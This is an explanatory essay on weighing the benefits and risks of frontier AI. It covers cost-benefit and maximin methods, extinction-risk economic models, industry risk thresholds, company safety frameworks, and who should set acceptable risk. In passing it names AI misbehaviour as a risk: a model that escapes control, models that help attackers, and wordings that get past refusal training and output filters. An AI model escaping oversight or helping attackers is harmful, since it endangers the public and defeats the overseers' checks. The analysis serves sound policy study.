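A model that finds security flaws helps whoever is using it. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. This head start lasted about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

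The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that discovering flaws protects key services only if their operators can identify the affected systems and install the fixes. A hospital with an old scanner that its maker no longer updates gains nothing, and may even be worse off, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Tools that find flaws in code also don't protect against leaked passwords.

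Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This complicates the argument that the model benefits defenders, because they need to find flaws, while attackers can do plenty of damage by exploiting known ones that owners haven't fixed. Defenders also use exploits, though, to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix first.

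The benefit of this ability, like the risk, therefore depends on who gets access first and how quickly owners install fixes. To estimate the benefit of Project Glasswing, someone would have to count the flaws that owners fixed during those two months and that attackers would otherwise have exploited.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

A model can have a large net benefit and still cause severe losses for some people. If a hypothetical model made 30 million people £400 a year better off and cost 100,000 others £20,000 each, the gains would be £12 billion, the losses £2 billion and the net benefit £10 billion. It is common for many people to gain a little while a few, who may never have used the model, lose a lot.

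In late November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Officials took some services offline, but Lynch and Corbett report in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that payments continued and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham also said that the public sector was bearing much of a surge in AI-assisted attacks. Many people who depend on those services will never own shares in an AI company or use a chatbot at work.

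People who use AI at work don't necessarily earn more from it. Imas describes a Danish study of 25,000 workers in jobs that AI can affect. In firms that provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, the researchers could rule out any average effect on pay larger than 2%. In controlled experiments, less experienced workers usually gain most from AI, but across the economy better-paid office staff tend to use it most. A trial of an AI adviser with 640 small businesses in Kenya found no average effect on profits, because the adviser helped the stronger businesses and hurt the weaker ones.

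The same problem could become much larger. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's institute, models three futures for the United States. In the most extreme, GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030, but workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning*, wages in office and other cognitive jobs end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, wages in other jobs 33.6% higher, and income from capital 81.4% higher. The overall gain is almost three times what the cognitive workers lose, so the winners could afford to compensate them. That would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, and no country has ever transferred that much to workers displaced by a technology.

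## Comparing benefits with risks when the odds are unknown

Even after officials estimate how much harm a model adds and how much people would lose if the government held it back, they have to compare deaths with money, and there may be no agreement on how likely the deaths are. Finance ministries and regulators have several methods for this, which differ mainly in how much an official needs to know about the odds.

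### Cost-benefit analysis

Under standard cost-benefit analysis, a rule goes ahead if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, with each uncertain outcome weighted by its probability. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains that the method has been central to American rulemaking since 1981, and that a White House office reviews the analysis before approving any significant regulation.

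To compare deaths with dollars, analysts use the "value of a statistical life". It is not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies routinely use $10 million or more, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

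For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert thought that AI as good as the best virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major epidemic. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the added risk would mean 1,200 expected deaths a year, or $12 billion at the American value of $10 million per life. A rule that removed half of the added risk would be worth $6 billion a year, so it would pass if it cost $2 billion.

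The probability is the weak point in this calculation. In the institute's later survey, the middle half of the answers for the yearly risk of a large outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%. The same arithmetic gives an expected loss of $50 million a year at the low end and $10 billion at the high end. Spending $2 billion to halve that loss would be very poor value at the low end but good value at the high end. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify.

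### An official assessment that leaves out the harm

When officials can't quantify a harm, they tend to describe it in words, which leaves it out of the calculation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compared three ways of regulating AI in general over ten years.

| Option | Costs in money | Benefits in money | Reduction in harm |
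|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators follow voluntary principles | £203.4 million | £35.9 million | Low |
| Existing regulators must consider the principles, with central support (preferred) | £387.0 million | £35.9 million | Medium |
| A new AI regulator enforces binding rules | £7,566.7 million | £56.7 million | High |

The only benefit with a money value in the totals is extra demand for AI products as the public comes to trust them. On these figures, every option loses money, so the government should do nothing. The department preferred the middle option anyway. That choice makes sense only if its unpriced benefits, including fewer harms and clearer rules, are worth at least £351 million over the decade. Rejecting the new regulator makes sense only if the extra protection it would bring is worth less than about £7.2 billion. Both judgements may be right, but neither was part of the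 calculation.

The cost estimates are also uncertain, despite being given to decimal places. The department based the compliance costs of the strictest option largely on the EU's assumptions about its AI Act, and assumed that the lighter options would cost a tenth as much per system.

No official cost-benefit assessment of a rule specifically for frontier models seems to be public, although the supporting documents for the EU's or South Korea's AI laws may contain something close. Phillips-Robins observed in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022) that no regulator had tried, in a public assessment, to value protection against hostile AI, or even against pandemics.

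In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations or running very large computing clusters. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and the paperwork to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, but the proposal's section on rulemaking requirements gave no monetary value for the benefits. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order four months later.

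*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that official estimates like this one are too low. AEI asked three LLMs how many hours a company would need to comply in its first year. The official figure is 333. Claude answered 1,140, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280, which is weak evidence that official estimates are generally too low.

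### Break-even analysis

If officials know roughly what a rule costs but not how much harm it would prevent, they can turn the question round and ask how much it would have to prevent:

$$\Delta p = \frac{C}{H}$$

Here $C$ is the yearly cost of the rule, $H$ is the size of the harm, and $\Delta p$ is how much the rule must cut the harm's yearly probability to break even. For example, suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and guards against a $1 trillion harm (100,000 deaths valued at $10 million each). It breaks even if it cuts the harm's yearly probability by 0.2 percentage points.

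A rule on AI can remove only the risk that AI adds, so the next step is to compare the 0.2 points with that.

| Yearly risk added by AI | Share of it that the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | A fifth |
| 0.5 points | Two fifths |
| 0.2 points | All of it |
| 0.1 points | Even a perfect rule does not pay |

An official can make this comparison without knowing the exact probability, as long as they have some confidence about which row applies. If they accept the survey's estimate of 1.2 added points, the rule has to remove about a sixth of the added risk to be justified. Someone who gives more weight to Active Site's laboratory trial, in which LLMs made no clear difference to novices, might put the added risk below 0.2 points and reject the rule however well it worked. The two can at least see that they disagree about the size of the added risk.

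Break-even analysis is most useful when the answer isn't close. At an invented $200 an hour, the 5,000 hours of paperwork in the BIS proposal would cost $1 million a year. Against a $1 trillion harm, the reports would have to cut the yearly chance by one in a million. Even if BIS had underestimated the hours tenfold, one in 100,000 would do. (Reports prevent nothing by themselves, of course, so somebody would have to act on them.)

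Sunstein gives two similar examples. A cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion should go ahead, even if nobody can assign probabilities within that range. A technology that does $500 million of harm and has benefits between $600 million and $500 billion shouldn't be banned. Both cases are easy because even the lowest possible benefit exceeds the cost or harm. If the possible harm runs from nothing to human extinction, and the possible benefits are just as open-ended, regulators can't use this method to decide.

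The result also depends on the assumed size of the catastrophe, so anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing a suitable death toll. If the catastrophe kills a million people instead of 100,000, the rule has to cut its yearly chance by only 0.02 percentage points to be justified. If AI adds 0.1 points to that chance, the rule needs to remove a fifth of the added risk.

### Release or delay

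Suppose a government must either let a company release a model or delay the release, without knowing whether the model is safe or dangerous. The figures are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −1,000 |
| Delay | +80 | −200 |

If $p$ is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected values are

$$\text{release} = 100 - 1{,}100p \qquad \text{delay} = 80 - 280p$$

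Release is better only if $820p$ is less than 20, which means a chance below about 2.4%.

If the officials have no idea what $p$ is, they could treat the two cases as equally likely, a rule called the principle of insufficient reason. Release then has an expected value of −450 and delay −60. Sunstein calls the principle arbitrary, because having no information about the odds is not a reason to think they are equal. The result also depends on how the officials divide up the cases. If they split "dangerous" into "helps attackers" and "escapes control", the chance of danger rises from a half to two thirds without any new evidence.

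They could instead use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 for release and −200 for delay, so they would delay, even if the chance of danger were one in a billion.

Phillips-Robins points out that refusing to give odds doesn't avoid the question. The government must either release or delay, and if it cares about expected value, delaying amounts to acting as if the chance were above 2.4%. An official who thinks the real chance is far lower or far higher can therefore tell which choice has the higher expected value, though the 2.4% is not itself an estimate of the real odds.

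Robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, avoids committing to one probability. Analysts test each option in many plausible futures and look for one that does tolerably in most of them. For example, if the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.1%, delay is worse than release by about $19 billion. If the chance is 10%, delay is better by $62 billion. The possible gain from delay is therefore much larger than the possible loss. But if a dangerous model would cost only $300 billion after immediate release, release is better at both probabilities. Somebody still has to decide which futures are plausible, and Ziosi and colleagues report that the technique is largely untested for frontier AI.

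All these methods also assume that the officials can list the outcomes, so none of them covers harms that nobody has imagined.

### When to plan for the worst case

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was a sensible rule only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

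The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle. Suppose option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and the odds of each outcome are unknown. Most people would take B. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, so an official can't justify a ban merely by describing a possible disaster.

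Sunstein accepts the reasoning but doubts that it covers many real decisions. If safety requires giving up very little, nobody needs a special rule to choose it. Usually it requires giving up a lot, so the decision fails Rawls's condition that the chooser care little about the gains. Eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing large gains in income, health and safety. A government that applied maximin to every possible catastrophe could also spend its whole budget on hazards with unknown odds and have nothing left for serious ones that are 90% likely.

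Economists have long objected that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken when the odds really are unknown, because it relies on comparing a tiny chance of disaster with a large chance of gain.

Sunstein would ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the alternative's, and how much people would lose by avoiding that worst case, rather than apply a fixed rule. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. If a technology might bring $2 billion a year and could at worst lose $10 million, a ban would satisfy maximin but make little sense. In the release table, delay gives up 20 in the good case and avoids a loss of 800 in the bad one, which is close to the kind of case in which Sunstein would accept maximin.

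Adding an option can change the answer. If the options include a permanent ban, worth zero whether the model is safe or dangerous, an official who follows maximin has to choose the ban, because zero is better than −200. But the ban has a higher expected value than delay only if the chance of danger is above about 29%.

Scoring the ban as zero is also unrealistic. If the model would have helped doctors find a treatment, some patients will die without that treatment. If a rival country releases a similar model, people may suffer the attacks anyway and have weaker tools for stopping them. When a ban could also lead to catastrophe, maximin no longer clearly recommends it. Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks partly because it is "practically indeterminate".

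Philosophers once offered nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases for maximin. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date, which is some reason for modesty about when to apply the rule. Even so, he would support strong protective measures against a real possibility of catastrophe when the odds are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### What waiting is worth

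Testers can use a delay to find out whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the chance of danger is 2%. In the table, release is then worth 78 and a delay without testing is worth 74.4, so the government should release. But if testing during the delay were certain to expose a dangerous model, and the government would then keep it off the market at no further loss, delay would be worth 98% of 80, or 78.4, which is slightly more than release. If the tests would catch only half of the dangerous models, delay would be worth 76.4, which is less than release. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether the tests are good enough and whether the government would act on a bad result.

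Governments also delay their own rules. In guidance that was in force until 2023, which Sunstein quotes, the White House told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that deferral has costs too. If the government postpones an AI rule while companies keep releasing models, it has in effect chosen the top row of the table. The harm can be permanent, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

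Governments could also let companies release their products and make them pay for any harm. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that liability and other rules that apply after the event outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is attractive for harms that a court can identify and a company can afford to pay for. But a $1 trillion loss would bankrupt almost any developer, and paying damages can't undo deaths. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if no review can intercept an irreversible action, detecting it later cannot replace preventing it. That condition fits some harms, such as the release of a virus, much better than others.

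### Economic growth against extinction

Some economists have modelled the most extreme form of the choice, where AI might make everyone rich or kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumes that AI would raise consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year, and that adopting it brings a single, immediate risk of human extinction. Jones asks how large a risk would be worth taking.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. Jones uses a standard formula for the well-being of a person who consumes $c$:

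$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how fast the gains shrink, and $\bar{u}$ is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. Jones chooses it so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which is roughly what the $10 million value of a life implies. If today's consumption counts as 1 and $\gamma$ is 2, the formula becomes $7 - 1/c$. Well-being is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold, and it stays below 7 however rich people become. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, every doubling of consumption adds about as much as the one before.

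The table gives the largest chance of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When $\gamma$ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk, because the ceiling of 7 is so close to 6. The values in the last column are higher because extra years of life aren't limited by that ceiling. Cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% would double life expectancy to 200 years.

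A simpler version of the model shows how sensitive the results are to the risk. Suppose that each year of using AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction, and that $\gamma$ is 1. Jones calculates that people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, they should stop immediately. Jones says the 1% and 2% figures are made up.

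Jones assumed 10% growth, about double the baseline that Moll and Imas suggest, to avoid understating AI's benefits. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would think extinction far worse. People on low incomes gain more from extra consumption, so in this model they would accept more risk than the rich, but one government's decision could expose both groups.

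The most important omission, which Jones acknowledges, is the possibility of delaying AI until it is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post for the effective altruism community, adds both a pause for safety work and economic growth that occurs without AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting high risks.

Jones's equations can be used to evaluate a ten-year delay. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 and adopting AI today carries a 4% risk, just under the cutoff. Waiting ten years is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 2.9%. If AI would also halve the death rate, however, a ten-year wait wouldn't be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk, because people would keep dying at the old rate in the meantime. So the assumption about growth matters less than the one about medicine, for which there is very little evidence.

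### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much society should spend on making extinction less likely. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000).

In the baseline case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the decade, about $13,400 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

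The zeros come from a simple condition. Spending anything is worthwhile only if

$$\xi \times T \times W > 1$$

where $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years available, and $W$ is the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP per head. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, which is 3. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the result is 0.3, and the best policy is to spend nothing. A tenfold change in one input therefore takes the answer from about a sixth of the economy to zero, and informed people disagree about such risks by more than a factor of ten.

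The value of $\xi$ has the least evidence behind it, because nobody knows how much safety money can buy. Jones draws it from between 0 and 0.99. The $10 million figure is also less reliable here, since it comes from small everyday risks and people can't pay more than they have. Each country would pay for its own safety measures while the whole world shared the protection, so governments have a reason to leave the spending to others.

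Jones compares the result with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a death rate of around 0.3%, but concedes that few people think that response was optimal. The better argument is that the model supports spending 1% of GDP, an enormous sum, in most runs without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They argue that democratic governments should not base this spending on the interests of future generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

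### Slower adoption when damage is permanent

*The A.I. Dilemma* assumes that society takes the whole risk at once and learns nothing along the way. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that firms can adopt a new technology one sector at a time, and that society gradually learns how dangerous it is. They conclude that adoption should begin slowly and usually speed up later. Jones also summarises the argument that delay can be right when some of the damage is irreversible.

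Their most surprising result is that it may be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. This happens when the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose adopting now brings $10 billion this year, while waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is harmful. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case adopting early causes irreversible damage equal to five times the technology's yearly output by then.

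If output stays at $10 billion, the expected damage from adopting a year early is 10% of $50 billion, or $5 billion. That is less than the $10 billion gained by starting early, so it is better to adopt now. If output triples to $30 billion, the expected damage rises to $15 billion while the gain from starting early is still $10 billion, so it is better to wait.

Without regulation, companies would adopt AI at the wrong pace, because they don't bear all the harm it causes. A single rule for every sector helps but generally doesn't solve the problem. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. For instance, a government might let software companies use a model before hospitals can.

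The case for adopting AI slowly depends on society learning about the dangers while it waits. Laboratory tests can reveal some dangers early, but if people learn mainly from use, slow adoption also slows learning. Sector-by-sector adoption is better suited to preventing accidents and misuse inside ordinary businesses than deliberate attacks. A bank or a hospital can wait for permission to use a new model, but a tax or a sectoral limit does little to stop a criminal who has downloaded one.

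## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

Under the methods described so far, officials have to weigh benefits and risks again for every new model. A government could instead decide in advance how much risk it will tolerate and hold every developer to that level, called the acceptable risk or risk tolerance. Regulators in several dangerous industries already do something like this.

### Limits in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine

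Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare four industries for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank.

| Industry | Limit | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Core damage: below 1 in 10,000 a year per reactor. Large release of radioactive material: below 1 in a million | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Nuclear power, France | Reactor failure: 1 in 100,000 a year per reactor | Nuclear safety authority |
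| Nuclear power, United Kingdom | As low as reasonably practicable, judged site by site | Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| Aviation, United States | Failure of a critical system: below 1 in a billion flight hours | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Food | Maximum pesticide residues and daily intakes of chemicals | National agencies, following international guidelines |
| Medicines | Benefits to patients must outweigh the risks, judged drug by drug | The FDA and its counterparts abroad |

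A country with 100 reactors that only just met the American limit would expect one damaged core per century. At the French limit, it would expect one every thousand years. Under the aviation limit, each critical system on an airliner that flies 100,000 hours before it retires has at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the aircraft's life.

Food limits are amounts rather than probabilities. To set a daily intake limit, toxicologists typically find the highest dose that does not harm laboratory animals and divide it by 100, in case people are more sensitive than the animals.

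The British nuclear rule, usually shortened to ALARP, requires operators to keep reducing risk until any further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it is worth. It does not centre on a single number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a second cooling pump would prevent £1 million of expected harm. An operator using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would refuse to pay £1.5 million for it. Under ALARP, the operator would probably have to buy it at that price, but not at £50 million.

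Requiring developers to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would suit AI in some ways, because officials wouldn't need to know the total risk and developers would have to do more as safety techniques improved. But if no practicable measure reduces a risk much, a developer can satisfy the rule while the risk stays very high. A regulator would need to add an upper limit on risk that applies however expensive it is to meet.

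Medicines are an exception, since regulators judge them case by case. Judging a medicine this way is easier than judging an LLM would be, because the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit.

In all four industries, a public body decides what is safe enough, the company has to prove that it complies, and inspectors come back to check. Governments often set up these systems only after a disaster. The United States passed its dam safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed, and the thalidomide scandal led to much of modern drug regulation.

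### What the companies promised at Seoul

Governments left AI developers to set their own limits on risk. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley Park, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would define for itself when a model's risks became "intolerable" and explain how it would keep them below that point. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case for this as reasonable at the time, since the companies understood their systems best and ordinary regulation couldn't keep up.

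Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve had published frameworks by December 2025. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

Nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds. If tests show that a model has a particular dangerous capability, the company must have specified protections in place before release, or sometimes during development. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, had a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Nine frameworks give conditions for stopping a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development.

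The thresholds look similar but use different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a dangerous model could stay below Meta's threshold if other tools already made the same attack possible. Two companies could therefore apply their own rules correctly to equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions.

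### A harm without a probability

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian company Cohere. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%.

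A complete risk tolerance names a harm and the highest probability of it that the company will accept. Several companies describe the harm fairly well. xAI specifies more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI specifies thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". No company states the highest probability it would accept.

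Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their ideal framework from an earlier paper that one of them led. Some of the low scores may mean only that companies chose a different approach. The scoring also involves judgement, and it covers what companies wrote, not what they do. But anyone can check that the documents give no probability, so that finding doesn't depend on the scoring.

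Several companies have since published fuller frameworks. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, found that these frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

### Laws that rely on the companies' own limits

New laws now require some of these previously voluntary documents but don't set the limits. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer sets its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk. The Code's measure on capability levels, as quoted by METR, requires at least one level, or "tier", that the model has not yet reached. When a new model reaches the top tier, the developer has to add a higher one. This gives officials a definite threshold to ask about, but a company could keep adding tiers as its models improved.

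California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their thresholds, and to follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable" than a promise to keep successful attacks on its safeguards below 1%, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague.

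### Why Anthropic stopped promising to meet its limit alone

Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023 and described it as a commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet that standard. The company dropped the commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The more demanding standard, a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, is now a recommendation to the industry. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while the others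 carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This argument suits Anthropic, which avoids the cost of a pause, but it's true that one company can't cap a risk that comes from several. The old policy also had a loophole in a footnote, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that they disliked the change at first but came to accept much of it. They think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. A threshold that triggers expensive safeguards or a pause also gives a company a reason to deny that its model has reached it. But they point out that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a published report justifying a model's release despite too high a risk will not get the same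 attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

### Why a numerical limit is hard to check

Suppose a government does set a number. It decides to tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI disaster of some defined size, and shares this equally among five developers with one model each. Each developer is then allowed a chance of 1 in 50,000 a year. (These figures are for illustration.)

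A developer might try to prove that it complies by pointing to its clean record. If the true yearly chance of disaster is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$, which for small $p$ is close to $e^{-pn}$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is within the limit, the record has to be long enough that a developer exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

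$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p} = 3 \times 50{,}000 = 150{,}000$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The developer would need about 150,000 model-years without a disaster, where a model-year is one model in use for one year. Even if the five records were pooled, the industry would need 30,000 disaster-free years to show that it met the 1 in 10,000 limit. Ten such years would rule out only a yearly chance of disaster above about 26%. Developers also replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so even a long record would be weak evidence about the latest model.

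Nuclear operators can't wait 10,000 years either, so engineers calculate the risk from the parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses its outside power once in ten years, that its backup generator fails once in 100 attempts, and that its last cooling system also fails once in 100. The chance that all three fail is

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

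a year. Engineers can check each figure against the records of similar equipment. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If a flood that stopped the generator always stopped the cooling system too, the chance would be 1 in 1,000.

An AI developer also has layers of protection, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running a separate filter on its output. But these layers don't have long failure records, and a wording that gets past one may get past the other. Unlike a flood at a plant, attackers also search for weaknesses on purpose.

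Numerical limits on a single safeguard are easier to test. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as an example, requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed. By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts in a row would be enough to show that a model meets this limit, provided the attempts resembled what real attackers try. None of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied had such a limit. The limit would need to be much stricter than 1%, because attackers can keep trying.

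### Numbers or capabilities

A limit has some use even if nobody can verify it precisely. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it. If the limit is an explicit figure, they can see when somebody relaxes it. A figure also separates disagreement about how likely a disaster is from disagreement about what likelihood is acceptable, which people often confuse.

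The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey shows what the illustrative limit would require of a government. The median expert's starting estimate for a major epidemic was 0.3% a year, already thirty times the limit, so the limit would have to apply to the risk that AI adds. If AI let half of non-experts make a live virus, the median estimate was 0.4%, even with stronger model safeguards and compulsory screening of genetic orders. Subtracting one median from another is rough, but the added risk would still be about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the limit. A government that enforced the limit would therefore have to keep such a model off the market even with both protections.

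Governments might reasonably conclude that 1 in 10,000 is too strict, or that the survey is too pessimistic. Experts' answers to such questions also vary so widely that governments could easily disagree about whether a model met the limit.

Capability limits avoid much of this difficulty, because testers can check before release whether a model can do a given task. A company can also prepare the matching safeguards in advance. But a capability is only a stand-in for risk. Anthropic now says it can't specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It asks for a reasoned case instead, and admits that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good one.

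The two approaches work best together. A government could choose a tolerable level of added risk, and specialists could estimate which abilities would push the risk above that level and set capability limits below that point, as toxicologists do when they set limits for food. The estimates would be rough, but when evidence like the laboratory trial with novices came in, the specialists could move a capability limit and explain why, without changing the amount of risk the public had agreed to bear.

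### Who should decide

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. The first was the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee concluded that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants AISI to supply technical evidence, ministers to set the limits, and a separate regulator to enforce them. The regulator could pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. The committee also says companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them.

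The companies told the committee's MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different thresholds and judge their own compliance. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, as its executive Tom Duff Gordon put it, "it didn't refuse enough". This is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a product, but the public can't tell how much refusing would have been enough, or whether a rival would have released the same model.

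Expertise helps to estimate how likely a disaster is, but a virologist is no better placed than anyone else to say whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is worth taking for faster economic growth. The people who would bear the risk never agreed to it, and a company that sets the limit for them benefits from setting it high. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had documented how it chose its risk tolerance, and almost none had sought outside guidance or public input.

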